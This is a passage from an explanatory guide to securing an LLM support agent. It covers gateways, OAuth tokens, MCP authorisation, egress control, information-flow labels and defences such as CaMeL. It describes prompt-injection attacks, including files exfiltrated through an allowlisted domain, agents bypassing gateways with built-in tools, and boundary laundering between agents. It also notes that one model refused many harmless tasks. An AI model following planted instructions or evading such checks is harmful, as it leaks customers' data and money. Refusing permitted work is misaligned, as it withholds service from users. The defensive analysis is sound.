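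Tran and colleagues offer a reference design and report no measurements. They acknowledge that an attacker could get a harmful action past the second check by manipulating the context the agent supplies. The shop could reduce this risk by taking the context from its own records where possible, as the refund rule does. The results for aiAuthZ and AIRGuard don't show how well the combination would work, because they come from different tests, neither of which includes this kind of sorting.

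### Ways around the gateway

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a call. Similarly, AIRGuard can check a call to a tool, but not the effects that happen inside the tool's own server.

The shop should therefore switch off every built-in tool that duplicates one behind the gateway, and check again after each update. It should also make the gateway the agent's only route to the network and keep the payment key on the gateway's side. An agent that finds another way to send a request would then lack both a network connection and the payment key.

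The payment service should enforce the most important limits too. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends this kind of backend check for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The gateway checks each call, and Kubernetes itself refuses certain changes from any agent, even one that has stolen a token and bypassed the gateway. The paper reports no measurements, but the same reasoning applies to refunds. If the payment service refuses to return more than the customer paid, a mistake in the gateway's rule costs the shop much less.

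### Permitted calls that combine into harm

Suppose an attacker emails the shop repeatedly, mentioning a different order number each time. If the agent looks up each order and includes the customer's address in its reply, the attacker slowly collects the customer list, even though the rules permit every lookup and message.

Kodathala accepts that aiAuthZ doesn't prevent such combinations. Its rate limits would slow this attack, but a shop that answers 500 emails a day needs a high limit. AIRGuard's record of earlier steps can catch sequences that its designers anticipated. The shop can do better in this case by connecting the two calls, so that the gateway releases an order's details only if the sender's address matches the customer on that order. If an attacker forges that address, the reply still goes to the real customer, as long as the mail rule allows replies only to the address in the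 shop's records.

To write such rules, the shop must work out in advance which combinations of tools are harmful. It should start with pairs in which one tool reads private data and the other sends something out, since those can do the most damage.

### Rules too coarse for useful work

AIRGuard's logs include an AgentTrap case in which the defence stopped an attack by blocking a step the agent needed for its task. A helper script for editing a presentation would have inserted a hidden note. AIRGuard blocked the script because the agent had permission to read and write files but not to run programs. The agent then reported that it could not complete the task. A more precise rule might have let a safe script run, but somebody would have had to determine that the script was safe.

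The shop's refund rule has a similar weakness. It denies any refund to a card other than the original, even when the customer's card has expired and the bank cannot redirect the money. If this happens often, the shop should escalate these refunds to the employee, who can confirm the new details by phone. She shouldn't remove the card check altogether, because it prevents attackers from sending refunds to themselves.

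Before enforcing a new rule, the shop can run it in log-only mode for a week or two while the employee continues to approve refunds herself. The shop can check the log for legitimate refunds that the rule would have blocked. At 500 emails a day, even a rule that wrongly blocks one call in a hundred will produce several examples within days, so the shop can correct it before it delays any customer's refund.

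## Whose authority an agent uses: identities, tokens and permissions

The payment service accepts or refuses each refund request largely based on the credential sent with it, so the shop's choice of credential determines how much a hijacked agent can do there.

### A shared key, the employee's login or a separate identity

The quickest arrangement is a shared key. The shop copies its accounts software's API key (a long password for programs) into the agent's payment connector. That key lets the agent refund any order and list every transaction. Fixed credentials like this are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 29% of 7,973 live remote servers relied on API keys or other fixed tokens.

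If a trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds asks the agent for one, the payment service receives a valid key and pays. It would also pay if the agent were following an instruction in a stranger's email. In both cases the agent is a confused deputy, because it uses the key's authority for someone who lacks that authority. The accounts software uses the same key and the payment log shows only the key, so the shop can't tell which of the two issued a refund, and revoking the key would stop both.

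In the second arrangement, the agent works under the employee's own login. The trainee can no longer get a refund through the agent, because it has only her rights. But a more senior employee can export the customer list and change prices, neither of which the agent needs to do to answer an email. A planted instruction can make the agent do either under the senior employee's login. The agent is still a confused deputy, now with the employee's authority, and if it exports the list, the log will attribute the export to her.

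In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity, and each request also includes the identity of the employee the agent is working for. A service can then check the rights of both and record both names. If the agent misbehaves, the shop can block it without locking the employee out.

### What the employee, the agent and the task have in common

With two identities and a known task, the shop can restrict the agent to actions that the employee may take, the agent itself may take and the task needs. If U, A and T are the sets of actions that meet these three conditions respectively, the effective permission is U ∩ A ∩ T.

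Suppose a customer writes that one of the two lamps on order 1042 arrived broken. She asks the shop to refund it and to cancel the other lamp, which is still in the warehouse. She also gives a new delivery address. The employee on duty is allowed to issue refunds but not to cancel shipments.

| Action | Employee may (U) | Agent may (A) | Task needs (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
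| Refund the broken lamp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Reply to the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Cancel the second lamp | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Change the delivery address | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Look up order 1043 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The agent may cancel shipments when it works for a manager, but this employee can't use the agent to cancel them. She can change the address herself, because the shop denies access to customer accounts only to the agent. Order 1043 belongs to someone else, so the agent has no reason to open it today.

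The first two sets rarely change, but the third changes with every email. If the model decides what the task needs, a planted instruction can expand the third set. Ordinary code can match the sender to order 1042, but it can't easily tell from free text whether she wants a refund or a replacement, so the shop would probably define the task as "actions on order 1042", which is looser than the table. Podala Narasimha applies the intersection only to the user and the agent, and recommends limiting the agent's tools by type of task.

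The rule also does not stop an attacker whose requests fall within all three sets. A customer who lies about a broken lamp is asking for an action that the employee and the agent are both allowed to take and that the task appears to need. Kodathala acknowledges the same gap in aiAuthZ.

### Exchanging one token for a narrower one

OAuth services identify callers by access tokens, pieces of data that a program presents instead of a password. Token exchange, an OAuth standard also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. For a refund, it could work like this:

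1. The employee logs in. The shop's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, sends the gateway a token that names her.
2. The agent proposes a refund, and the gateway checks a credential that belongs to the agent itself.
3. The gateway sends the authorisation server the employee's token and proof of the agent's identity. It asks for a token that permits refunds at the payment service and nothing else.
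4. The authorisation server checks that both proofs are valid, that this agent may act for this employee, and that each of them may issue refunds.
5. The authorisation server returns a new token.
6. The gateway sends the refund request with the new token, and the payment service checks the token before it pays.

The new token contains roughly these fields:

```
subject:   the employee
actor:     the support agent
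audience:  the payment service
scope:     issue refunds
expires:   five minutes after issue
```

The authorisation server signs the token, so changing any field invalidates it. The gateway keeps both tokens away from the agent, as it keeps the payment key outside the sandbox. The standard defines how to make the exchange, but whether the new token has narrower permissions depends on the authorisation server's policy. A badly configured server could return a token as broad as the original.

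The scope in this example covers refunds in general, not only a refund on order 1042, so the gateway or the payment service still has to check the order number and amount.

An agent's program can also state its name in each MCP request, but the name can't replace a credential. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that this field is optional, descriptive and unauthenticated. A malicious program could therefore call itself the shop's support agent.

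Another company's service may reject the shop's tokens, because it normally accepts only those from its own authorisation server. The shop could put its own small server in front of the payment service to check the exchanged token and then use the payment key. The payment company's log would still show only the key, so the shop would need to record both names itself. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization addresses part of this problem. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, it is now stable and lets a company grant its staff access to MCP servers centrally, through the service they already use to log in.

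### Tokens for one service only

Audience binding means that each token names the service it is for, and every other service rejects it. Suppose the shop connects its agent to a parcel-tracking server whose operator turns out to be malicious. If the agent's program sends that server a token that all the shop's services accept, the operator can use it to issue refunds. But if the token names only the parcel tracker, the payment service will reject it.

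The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, and requires servers to reject tokens not issued for them. But this works only if the authorisation server supports binding tokens to a named server. The shop can test this by sending its payment connector a valid token for the mail service, which the connector should reject.

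An MCP server often has to call another service. The rules require it to obtain a separate token for that service and forbid it from forwarding the one it received, even though forwarding is easiest. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why. If the second service accepts the client's original token, the client can contact it directly and skip the MCP server's rate limits and other checks. The second service's log may also attribute the request to the wrong program. And anyone who steals the token from one service can use it at the other.

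Glama's *ADR-005*, a design note for an MCP server that connects to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, describes this mistake. The server had been passing the tokens it received straight to Nextcloud. Its developers planned two replacements. By default, a token would name both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences, and administrators could choose token exchange instead. The default is easier to set up but less secure, because a token stolen from the MCP server would also work at Nextcloud.

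### Cutting off access

Audience binding does not stop a thief from using a stolen token at the service it names. A short lifetime limits how long the thief can use it and lets the shop withdraw access sooner. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the authorisation server, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires. If the shop revokes the agent's own credential, the authorisation server stops issuing new tokens at once, but existing ones may work for up to five more minutes.

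Programs use refresh tokens to obtain new access tokens. Refresh tokens last much longer than access tokens, so a thief who has one can keep renewing access after the first access token expires. MCP's rules therefore require the authorisation server to regularly replace the refresh tokens of programs that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop applications.

MCP's maintainers are also working on proof of possession, in which the client must show with each request that it holds a particular cryptographic key. A stolen token is then useless without the key. This doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the legitimate program around the agent holds the key and will sign the agent's requests.

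### How MCP's rules developed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the protocol's origins as a way to connect local tools. MCP's March 2025 changelog lists its first authorisation framework, based on OAuth 2.1.

At first, MCP servers were responsible for logging users in and issuing tokens. Parecki (2025) explains that the June 2025 version moved this work to a separate authorisation server, which made MCP more compatible with existing OAuth systems. That version also requires clients to name the server each token is for (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

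In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental consent. A client can start with few permissions, and if a call needs more, the server refuses it and lists what is missing. The client can then ask the user. Incremental consent follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs, but it also creates more approval prompts, and a planted instruction could trigger one. If a server doesn't specify which permissions a client needs, the protocol's rules from before July 2026 tell the client to request every permission the server advertises, which means broad access if the list is long.

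The July 2026 version deals with clients that use several authorisation servers. A malicious server might trick the client into handing over a login code that an honest server issued. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a client must now check the issuer's name, if the response includes it, before using the code. It must also keep credentials from different issuers separate.

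The same version deprecates but still supports dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself with an authorisation server automatically. In the preferred replacement, a program identifies itself by a web address, where it publishes a document listing the addresses that may receive its login codes.

Automatic registration can also create a confused deputy. Some MCP servers connect their users to another service and use a single fixed identity there for everyone. Once a user approves that identity, the service may store a cookie in her browser and stop asking. An attacker can then register a program with the MCP server and send her a link. If she opens it, the service skips its consent page because of the cookie, and the attacker's program gains access to her account. *Security Best Practices* requires the MCP server to show its own consent page for each new program to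 prevent this.

None of this covers the shop's order database, because its connector is a local server. Under the November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification, authorisation is optional, and local servers should take their credentials from the environment they run in. The connector's access therefore has to be limited through the permissions of the database account it uses.

### How far deployed servers lag behind

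For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent requests without credentials to 1,000 randomly chosen entries in the official MCP registry on 24 October 2026 and again on 24 November. In November, they could tell which generation of the protocol 549 servers supported.

| Support visible in November 2026 | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only versions before July 2026 | 400 | 72.9% |
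| Both old and new | 123 | 22.4% |
| Only the July 2026 version | 26 | 4.7% |

The share of servers that supported only older versions was 79.7% in October. By November it had fallen, partly because some servers had stopped responding. Of the 422 older-version servers that the researchers could classify in both months, 27 (6.4%) had added the new version, 16 of them under a single domain. Because many entries share an operator, the true November share could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%. The estimate excludes another 275 servers that required a login.

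Some servers are several versions behind. Of the 523 that answered the older type of request in November, 185 (35%) replied with a version from before November 2025. Seventeen of them used the original version, which had no authorisation requirements.

A server's protocol version does not reliably show how secure its authorisation is, though. Zhou and colleagues checked authentication directly and found that 40.55% of live remote servers offered their tools without any, while 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

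OAuth alone did not make a server secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers, which supports the decision to deprecate that method. The figure does not describe OAuth servers in general, because the study included only servers that offered dynamic client registration.

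Zhou and colleagues' sample is much larger than Padilla's, so their share of servers without OAuth (about 70%) is probably the better estimate. Hosting also makes a difference. In measurements from June 2025, Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 53 of 56 reachable servers on the hosting platform Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Smithery puts a login in front of all its servers, so developers there do not have to add one themselves.

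A login also prevents outsiders from scanning a server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions. To review a protected server before connecting the agent, the shop should use a test account with no access to real customers.

### Rules inside the service

A service's own rules apply even to requests that avoid the gateway. The shop can start by giving the agent a read-only account on the order database. Anthropic notes that companies can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to a live system. The agent cannot change an order through this account, even if it follows a planted instruction. But it can still read the whole customer list, so the account does not prevent the theft in the earlier example.

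Row-level rules do prevent it. Databases such as PostgreSQL let an administrator attach a condition to a table, and the database adds this condition to every query. In plain pseudocode:

```
the support agent's account may read a row of the orders table
only if its order number = the order set for the current email
```

If the agent asks for every order, it gets only the row for order 1042. The customer table needs a similar rule that returns only the customer on that order.

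Ordinary code in the connector must supply the setting for the current order, because an agent that can run its own database commands may be able to change the setting and read another row. The connector should also clear the setting after each email, so that the next customer's request doesn't start with the previous customer's order. In PostgreSQL, administrators and, by default, the account that owns the table bypass row-level rules, so the agent's account should not be an administrator or own the table.

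MCP servers that keep information between calls need a similar check. Since the July 2026 version removed sessions, a server may give the client a reference number for unfinished work, such as a half-completed refund. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating the number as proof of identity. The server should store the number with the user's verified identity and refuse it from anyone else. Otherwise, an attacker who obtained the number could take over the refund.

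### Scaling a workload, but not to zero

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper gives a detailed example for Kubernetes, where a workload runs as a number of identical copies. An agent that manages the workload may need to add copies when traffic is heavy and remove them when it is light. Setting the number of copies to zero switches the workload off.

Kubernetes role-based permissions can allow or forbid an agent to scale a workload, but they cannot distinguish scaling to three copies from scaling to zero. An admission policy can, because Kubernetes uses it to check the content of each change before accepting it. The paper's policy applies to accounts reserved for agents. It refuses any change that would leave a workload with zero copies, any deletion of a workload, and any change to workloads in the areas reserved for Kubernetes or the agents. If Kubernetes cannot evaluate the policy, it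 refuses the request.

Kubernetes runs this check itself, so bypassing the gateway does not avoid it. The paper describes its policies as illustrative and reports no measurements, so the argument for them depends on how Kubernetes processes requests.

The policy recognises an agent by its account name, so a token stolen from a program with a different kind of account would not trigger it. The paper also suggests that an agent could impersonate the user it works for, so that Kubernetes applies that user's permissions. A policy that looks only for agent accounts would miss these requests, because Kubernetes would treat them as the user's. Combining the two ideas would therefore require extending the policy to impersonated requests.

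The rule also permits a change from 50 copies to one, which could disable a busy service almost as effectively as cutting them to zero. A minimum for each workload would be safer, though somebody would have to choose it and keep it up to date.

### Should an agent have its own identity?

Developers have not agreed on whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's. Inheriting is easier to manage, because the company's existing permissions apply automatically. If an employee changes jobs or leaves, her agent's access changes with hers, and the agent cannot exceed her rights. But an agent rarely needs all of those rights, and nobody can tell from the logs whether she or the agent took an action.

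A separate identity can have fewer rights and produces clearer logs. But those rights can gradually expand to cover everything the agent does for anyone. An agent that serves both trainees and managers would need a manager's rights, and unless services also check who asked, a trainee could use them. The company also has to manage an extra account for every agent and remember to delete it when the agent is retired.

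Anthropic expects the answer may be a mixture of the two. Podala Narasimha recommends a mixture in which each agent has its own identity and must also carry the user's authority when it acts for a user.

Kodathala compared three designs on nine incidents from a published study of live agents. aiAuthZ, which checks both the person and the arguments, blocked all nine. A design that checked arguments without verifying the person blocked four, and one that used delegation tokens without checking arguments blocked none. Kodathala modelled the two alternatives on other people's systems and left out two incidents that authorisation could not address, so the results probably overstate how well aiAuthZ performs. Even so, a token naming both parties seems to provide little protection if it permits too much.

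The disagreement is sharpest over agents that work when nobody is present. In aiAuthZ, a tool call succeeds only within a limited time after a message from a verified person, so an agent that starts work by itself at night has no authority. Model Context Protocol's maintainers expect such agents to become more common, but acknowledged in August 2026 that the protocol's authorisation is built around a person approving access in a browser.

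The November 2026 roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out plans for a standard way for an agent to reach servers under either its own identity or one that a user has delegated to it. It also includes token exchange and a way for agents to delegate reduced authority to the agents they start. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a commitment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents, which Anthropic cites alongside its call for common identity standards.

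The shop does not have to wait for a standard. At night, its agent could use its own identity to look up orders and draft replies, which the employee can review before they go out. Refunds would require a token that also names an employee, so they would wait until someone logs in the next morning.

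## Controlling where data can flow

A narrow token limits what each call can do, but not where the result goes next. The shop's agent may read an order with one valid token and send an email with another. An attacker can plant an instruction that uses these two permitted steps to steal the order data, so the shop also needs rules about how data moves between tools.

### Three ingredients of a theft

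*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The shop's agent has all three because it has the order database, the customers' emails and the mail tool.

Willison's examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's MCP server. The GitHub server alone supplied the whole combination, because an agent using it could read public issues that anyone can write, read private code repositories, and publish what it found in a proposed code change. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases Willison has collected, usually by blocking the route through which data left. They cannot do this for a user who connects tools from several companies, because no single vendor controls the combination.

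Data can also leave through routes that are easy to overlook, such as a request that loads an image or a link that somebody clicks. If the shop's employee reviews drafts in a window that loads images, an image address written by the agent could send out a customer's details before she has approved anything. The shop should display the drafts as plain text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. In any one session, which starts with a fresh context, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

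- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

The two lists differ mainly in the last property. The trifecta covers only data theft, but a fraudulent refund costs the shop money without sending data anywhere. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's version because it includes actions that change things, such as refunds. He later added to the post an objection that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and posts on the shop's public page could publish insults in the shop's name.

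### What the shop's agent loses without each ingredient

Meta works through the options for an email assistant. The same exercise for the shop shows how much each one costs.

| Removed | What the agent can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Help staff with stock lists and reports | Read email from customers |
| Private data | Explain the returns policy and usual delivery times | Find out where a customer's parcel is |
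| Sending and changing things | Draft replies and suggest refunds | Send a reply or issue a refund without the employee |

The first option removes the agent's main job. The second limits it to questions that the shop's website probably answers already. The third keeps the most useful work, but reviewing 500 drafts at 30 seconds each would take the employee more than four hours a day, and she would soon stop reading them closely.

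The shop can instead narrow two of the ingredients, using the row-level rules in its database and the fixed limits on recipients and refunds. The agent can then see only private data that the person writing to it is already allowed to see, and an attacker gains little by taking it over. This follows the purpose of Meta's rule more than its wording, because the rule allows automatic replies only to trusted recipients, and a customer complaining about a lamp isn't one.

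Meta also allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session, as long as it cannot switch back. The shop's agent could fetch the courier's tracking page first, while its context contains no private data. The program would then disable web access before the agent opens the order. A hostile tracking page might still influence the agent, but the agent could no longer send the order's details in a web request.

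Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes by the model, and that a design satisfying it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Denying network access by default

Egress control blocks every outgoing connection except those the shop has approved. Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes starts by denying all traffic to and from the agent. It then allows name lookups, connections to the tool gateway, and connections to a short list of hosts, typically just the service that runs the model. The rules identify these hosts by name because their IP addresses change.

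In this design, the agent has no direct route to Kubernetes, so it can change the system only through the gateway. Sandboxes for code that the agent writes usually have no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the request goes through a proxy that inspects it, and it needs approval.

In the shop, a web request from the agent would go through four steps:

1. The firewall blocks direct connections, so the request has to go to a proxy outside the sandbox.
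2. The proxy compares the host's name with the approved list and refuses any host that isn't on it.
3. For an approved host, the proxy decrypts the request and checks what it would do, such as read a page or upload a file, and which account it uses.
4. The proxy forwards the request and logs it.

A proxy that does not decrypt HTTPS traffic cannot distinguish reading a page from uploading a file to the same site. The proxy can decrypt this traffic only if the agent's programs accept its certificate.

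The address of a page can carry stolen data. Meta suggests that a travel assistant open only addresses from trusted sources, and none that it composed itself. The shop can apply this to the courier's website by having ordinary code build the tracking link from the parcel number in the order record. The agent then chooses whether to check the parcel but doesn't write any part of the address.

### Files that left through an approved domain

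A flaw in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine, shows why a list of allowed hosts is not enough. Cowork's proxy had to allow connections to api.anthropic.com because the product cannot work without Anthropic's service, but that service also lets customers upload files to their accounts.

An outside researcher reported an attack to Anthropic in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist, so the files ended up in the attacker's account even though the virtual machine's isolation worked as designed.

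Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its service and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's servers could not make the same check, because they cannot tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy, so the fix probably depends on the agent's code having limited rights.

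Anthropic concluded that approving a domain gives the agent access to every function available there. As in the phishing exercise, the data left through a permitted route, and the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect.

The shop has the same problem with its mail provider. An approved connection to that provider may also let the agent log in to an attacker's mailbox there, or create a rule that forwards all the shop's mail. For each host on its list, the shop should therefore specify which function the agent needs and which account it should use, and have the proxy refuse everything else.

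### Labels that follow the data

Egress control checks where a message is going but not whether the recipient should see its contents, such as the employee's note about a difficult customer. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and passing the labels on to everything made from that data.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two labels. An integrity label records whether a value is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a program combines two values, the result is untrusted if either source was untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

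Suppose the agent drafts a reply from order 1042, which staff and the customer may read, and from the employee's note, which only staff may read. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x:

R(reply) = R(order) ∩ R(note) = {staff, customer} ∩ {staff} = {staff}

The program therefore blocks the reply to the customer. The rule is dependable because the program doesn't need to determine whether the text reveals anything. However, it would also block the reply if the model had read the note and used none of it.

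Kolluri and colleagues apply two rules before a tool call:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences goes ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out goes ahead only if every recipient may read that data.

A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. An email to a customer can go out under the permitted-flow rule even though the customer's message prompted it. A refund is harder because customers nearly always request it, and the trusted-action rule then requires the employee's approval. To avoid needing that approval, the shop would have to add an exception for refunds that pass the gateway's checks on the card, the price and the order.

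### Planning before reading: how CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

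The 2023 design had a gap. If the privileged model needed an address from a document, a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send a file there without ever seeing the substitution. CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
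2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program. It calls the tools and stores their results in variables that the privileged model cannot read.
3. When the program needs something from free text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a date or an address.
4. The interpreter records the sources of every value and checks the security rules before each tool call. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter can refuse it or ask the user.

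Suppose the employee tells the agent to answer the next customer email. The privileged model might write a plan like this, shown here in plain pseudocode:

```
email = read the next customer email
order = look up the order that matches email.sender
reply = quarantined model drafts an answer from email and order
send reply to the customer address stored in order
```

The next email is the delivery complaint with a planted request for the full customer list. The program opens it only after the plan is complete, and no step in the plan reads the list. The quarantined model reads the planted request and may try to obey it, but it can only write a strange draft because it cannot query the database or send mail.

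The interpreter labels the values as follows:

| Value | Sources | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | The sender | No | Staff and the sender |
| order | The database, searched with the sender's address | No | Staff and the customer on the order |
| reply | email and order | No | Staff, and the customer if she is also the sender |

The order counts as untrusted because the program used a stranger's address to choose which record to open. That doesn't prevent a legitimate reply, since the customer on the order is allowed to read it.

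The labels also prevent leaks when the plan is less careful. Suppose the privileged model had told the quarantined model to find a reply address in the text of the email, and the attacker had planted one there. The owner of that address is not allowed to read the order, so the interpreter would block the message. If the plan had used the customer list for a legitimate purpose, only staff would be allowed to read anything made from it, so the interpreter would block the result from being sent outside.

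Willison points out a benefit for privacy too. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model on the shop's own computer might be good enough. The company that supplies the planning model would then never receive the customers' emails.

### What the separation costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under the paper's own system. CaMeL's published code had to be adapted to the paper's test set-up, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion from such designs at up to 30% on the same benchmark.

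Part of this loss comes from fixing the plan in advance. ELBA, the system presented in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), avoids that restriction. The agent writes its steps as small programs in Haskell, a programming language whose type checker can reject a forbidden step before it runs. The agent may read untrusted data and then decide what to do next, but its privileges drop to those of the data's source. ELBA therefore enforces in code the rule from the exchange between Willison and Bista. It completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced security rules.

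Every model in that comparison resisted all 105 of the benchmark's attacks even without the rules, so the standard test could not measure the rules' effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case for ELBA by forcing any sub-agent that read a planted instruction to carry it out. The results come from 735 cases per model.

| Model | Attack success without rules | With rules | Tasks completed without rules | With rules |
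|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate against a text classifier, because the test assumes that the attacker has already fooled the model, so better wording would not have helped. But the rules also lowered the agents' task completion rate by 23 to 33 percentage points, because they blocked some legitimate steps along with the harmful ones.

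### Fewer questions for the employee

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. An unprotected agent completes more tasks on a benchmark, but in a real product a person would have to approve many of its actions. They therefore used AgentDojo and OpenAI's o3-mini model to count how often each agent needed a person.

| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
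|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |

Their own agent, Prudentia, raised the last figure to 59.1%. It receives the rules in advance and tries to plan around them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user endorses a malicious email, the attacker's instructions can also lead to several actions without separate approval.

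The researchers assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones, but the experiments on approval fatigue make that doubtful. Still, an employee who sees a third as many prompts is more likely to read them.

Hiding untrusted text can even help an agent finish its work. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites, planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. But unlike answering customers, the user's tasks in this benchmark, posting a comment or upvoting a post, don't require the agent to understand what strangers have written.

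### When one agent instructs another

The shop might later split the work between an agent that reads email, an agent that sends it, and an orchestrator that directs both. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent separately with CaMeL does not protect the group.

In their demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the applicants' details from a database that also contains a planted instruction. The orchestrator treats the result as untrusted and never passes it to its planning model, but it does insert the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as trusted because it comes from the orchestrator, which is its user. Its planner reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.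 The researchers call this boundary laundering.

The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels between them: one for instructions, which the receiving agent's planner can read, and one for data, which keeps its labels and which the planner cannot read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains something from a tool's output. An orchestrator could tell the shop's mail agent to send "the attached reply to the attached address", but it could not paste a customer's words into the instruction.

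The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Each model faced 949 attacks per set-up, so the true success rate of similar attacks on any one model with Multi-CaMeL could still be as high as 0.4%. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The researchers switched off all rules about who may receive data, so these results measure only the separation of plans from data.

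Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed, both there and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo tasks without CaMeL | With Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench tasks without CaMeL | With Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69% | 53% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 87% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
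| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78% | 25% | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76% | 27% | 76% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 28% | 7% | 64% | 27% |

Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion as modest for the strongest models, and it is smaller than for GPT-4.1. But GPT-5.5 completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks on MultiAgentDojo, where no attack had succeeded against it even without the defence. The benefit for such a model is protection against attacks stronger than the benchmark's fixed ones, which this test does not measure. Fable 5's results are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks. Among the tasks it did not refuse, its completion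 rate fell only from 91% to 84%.

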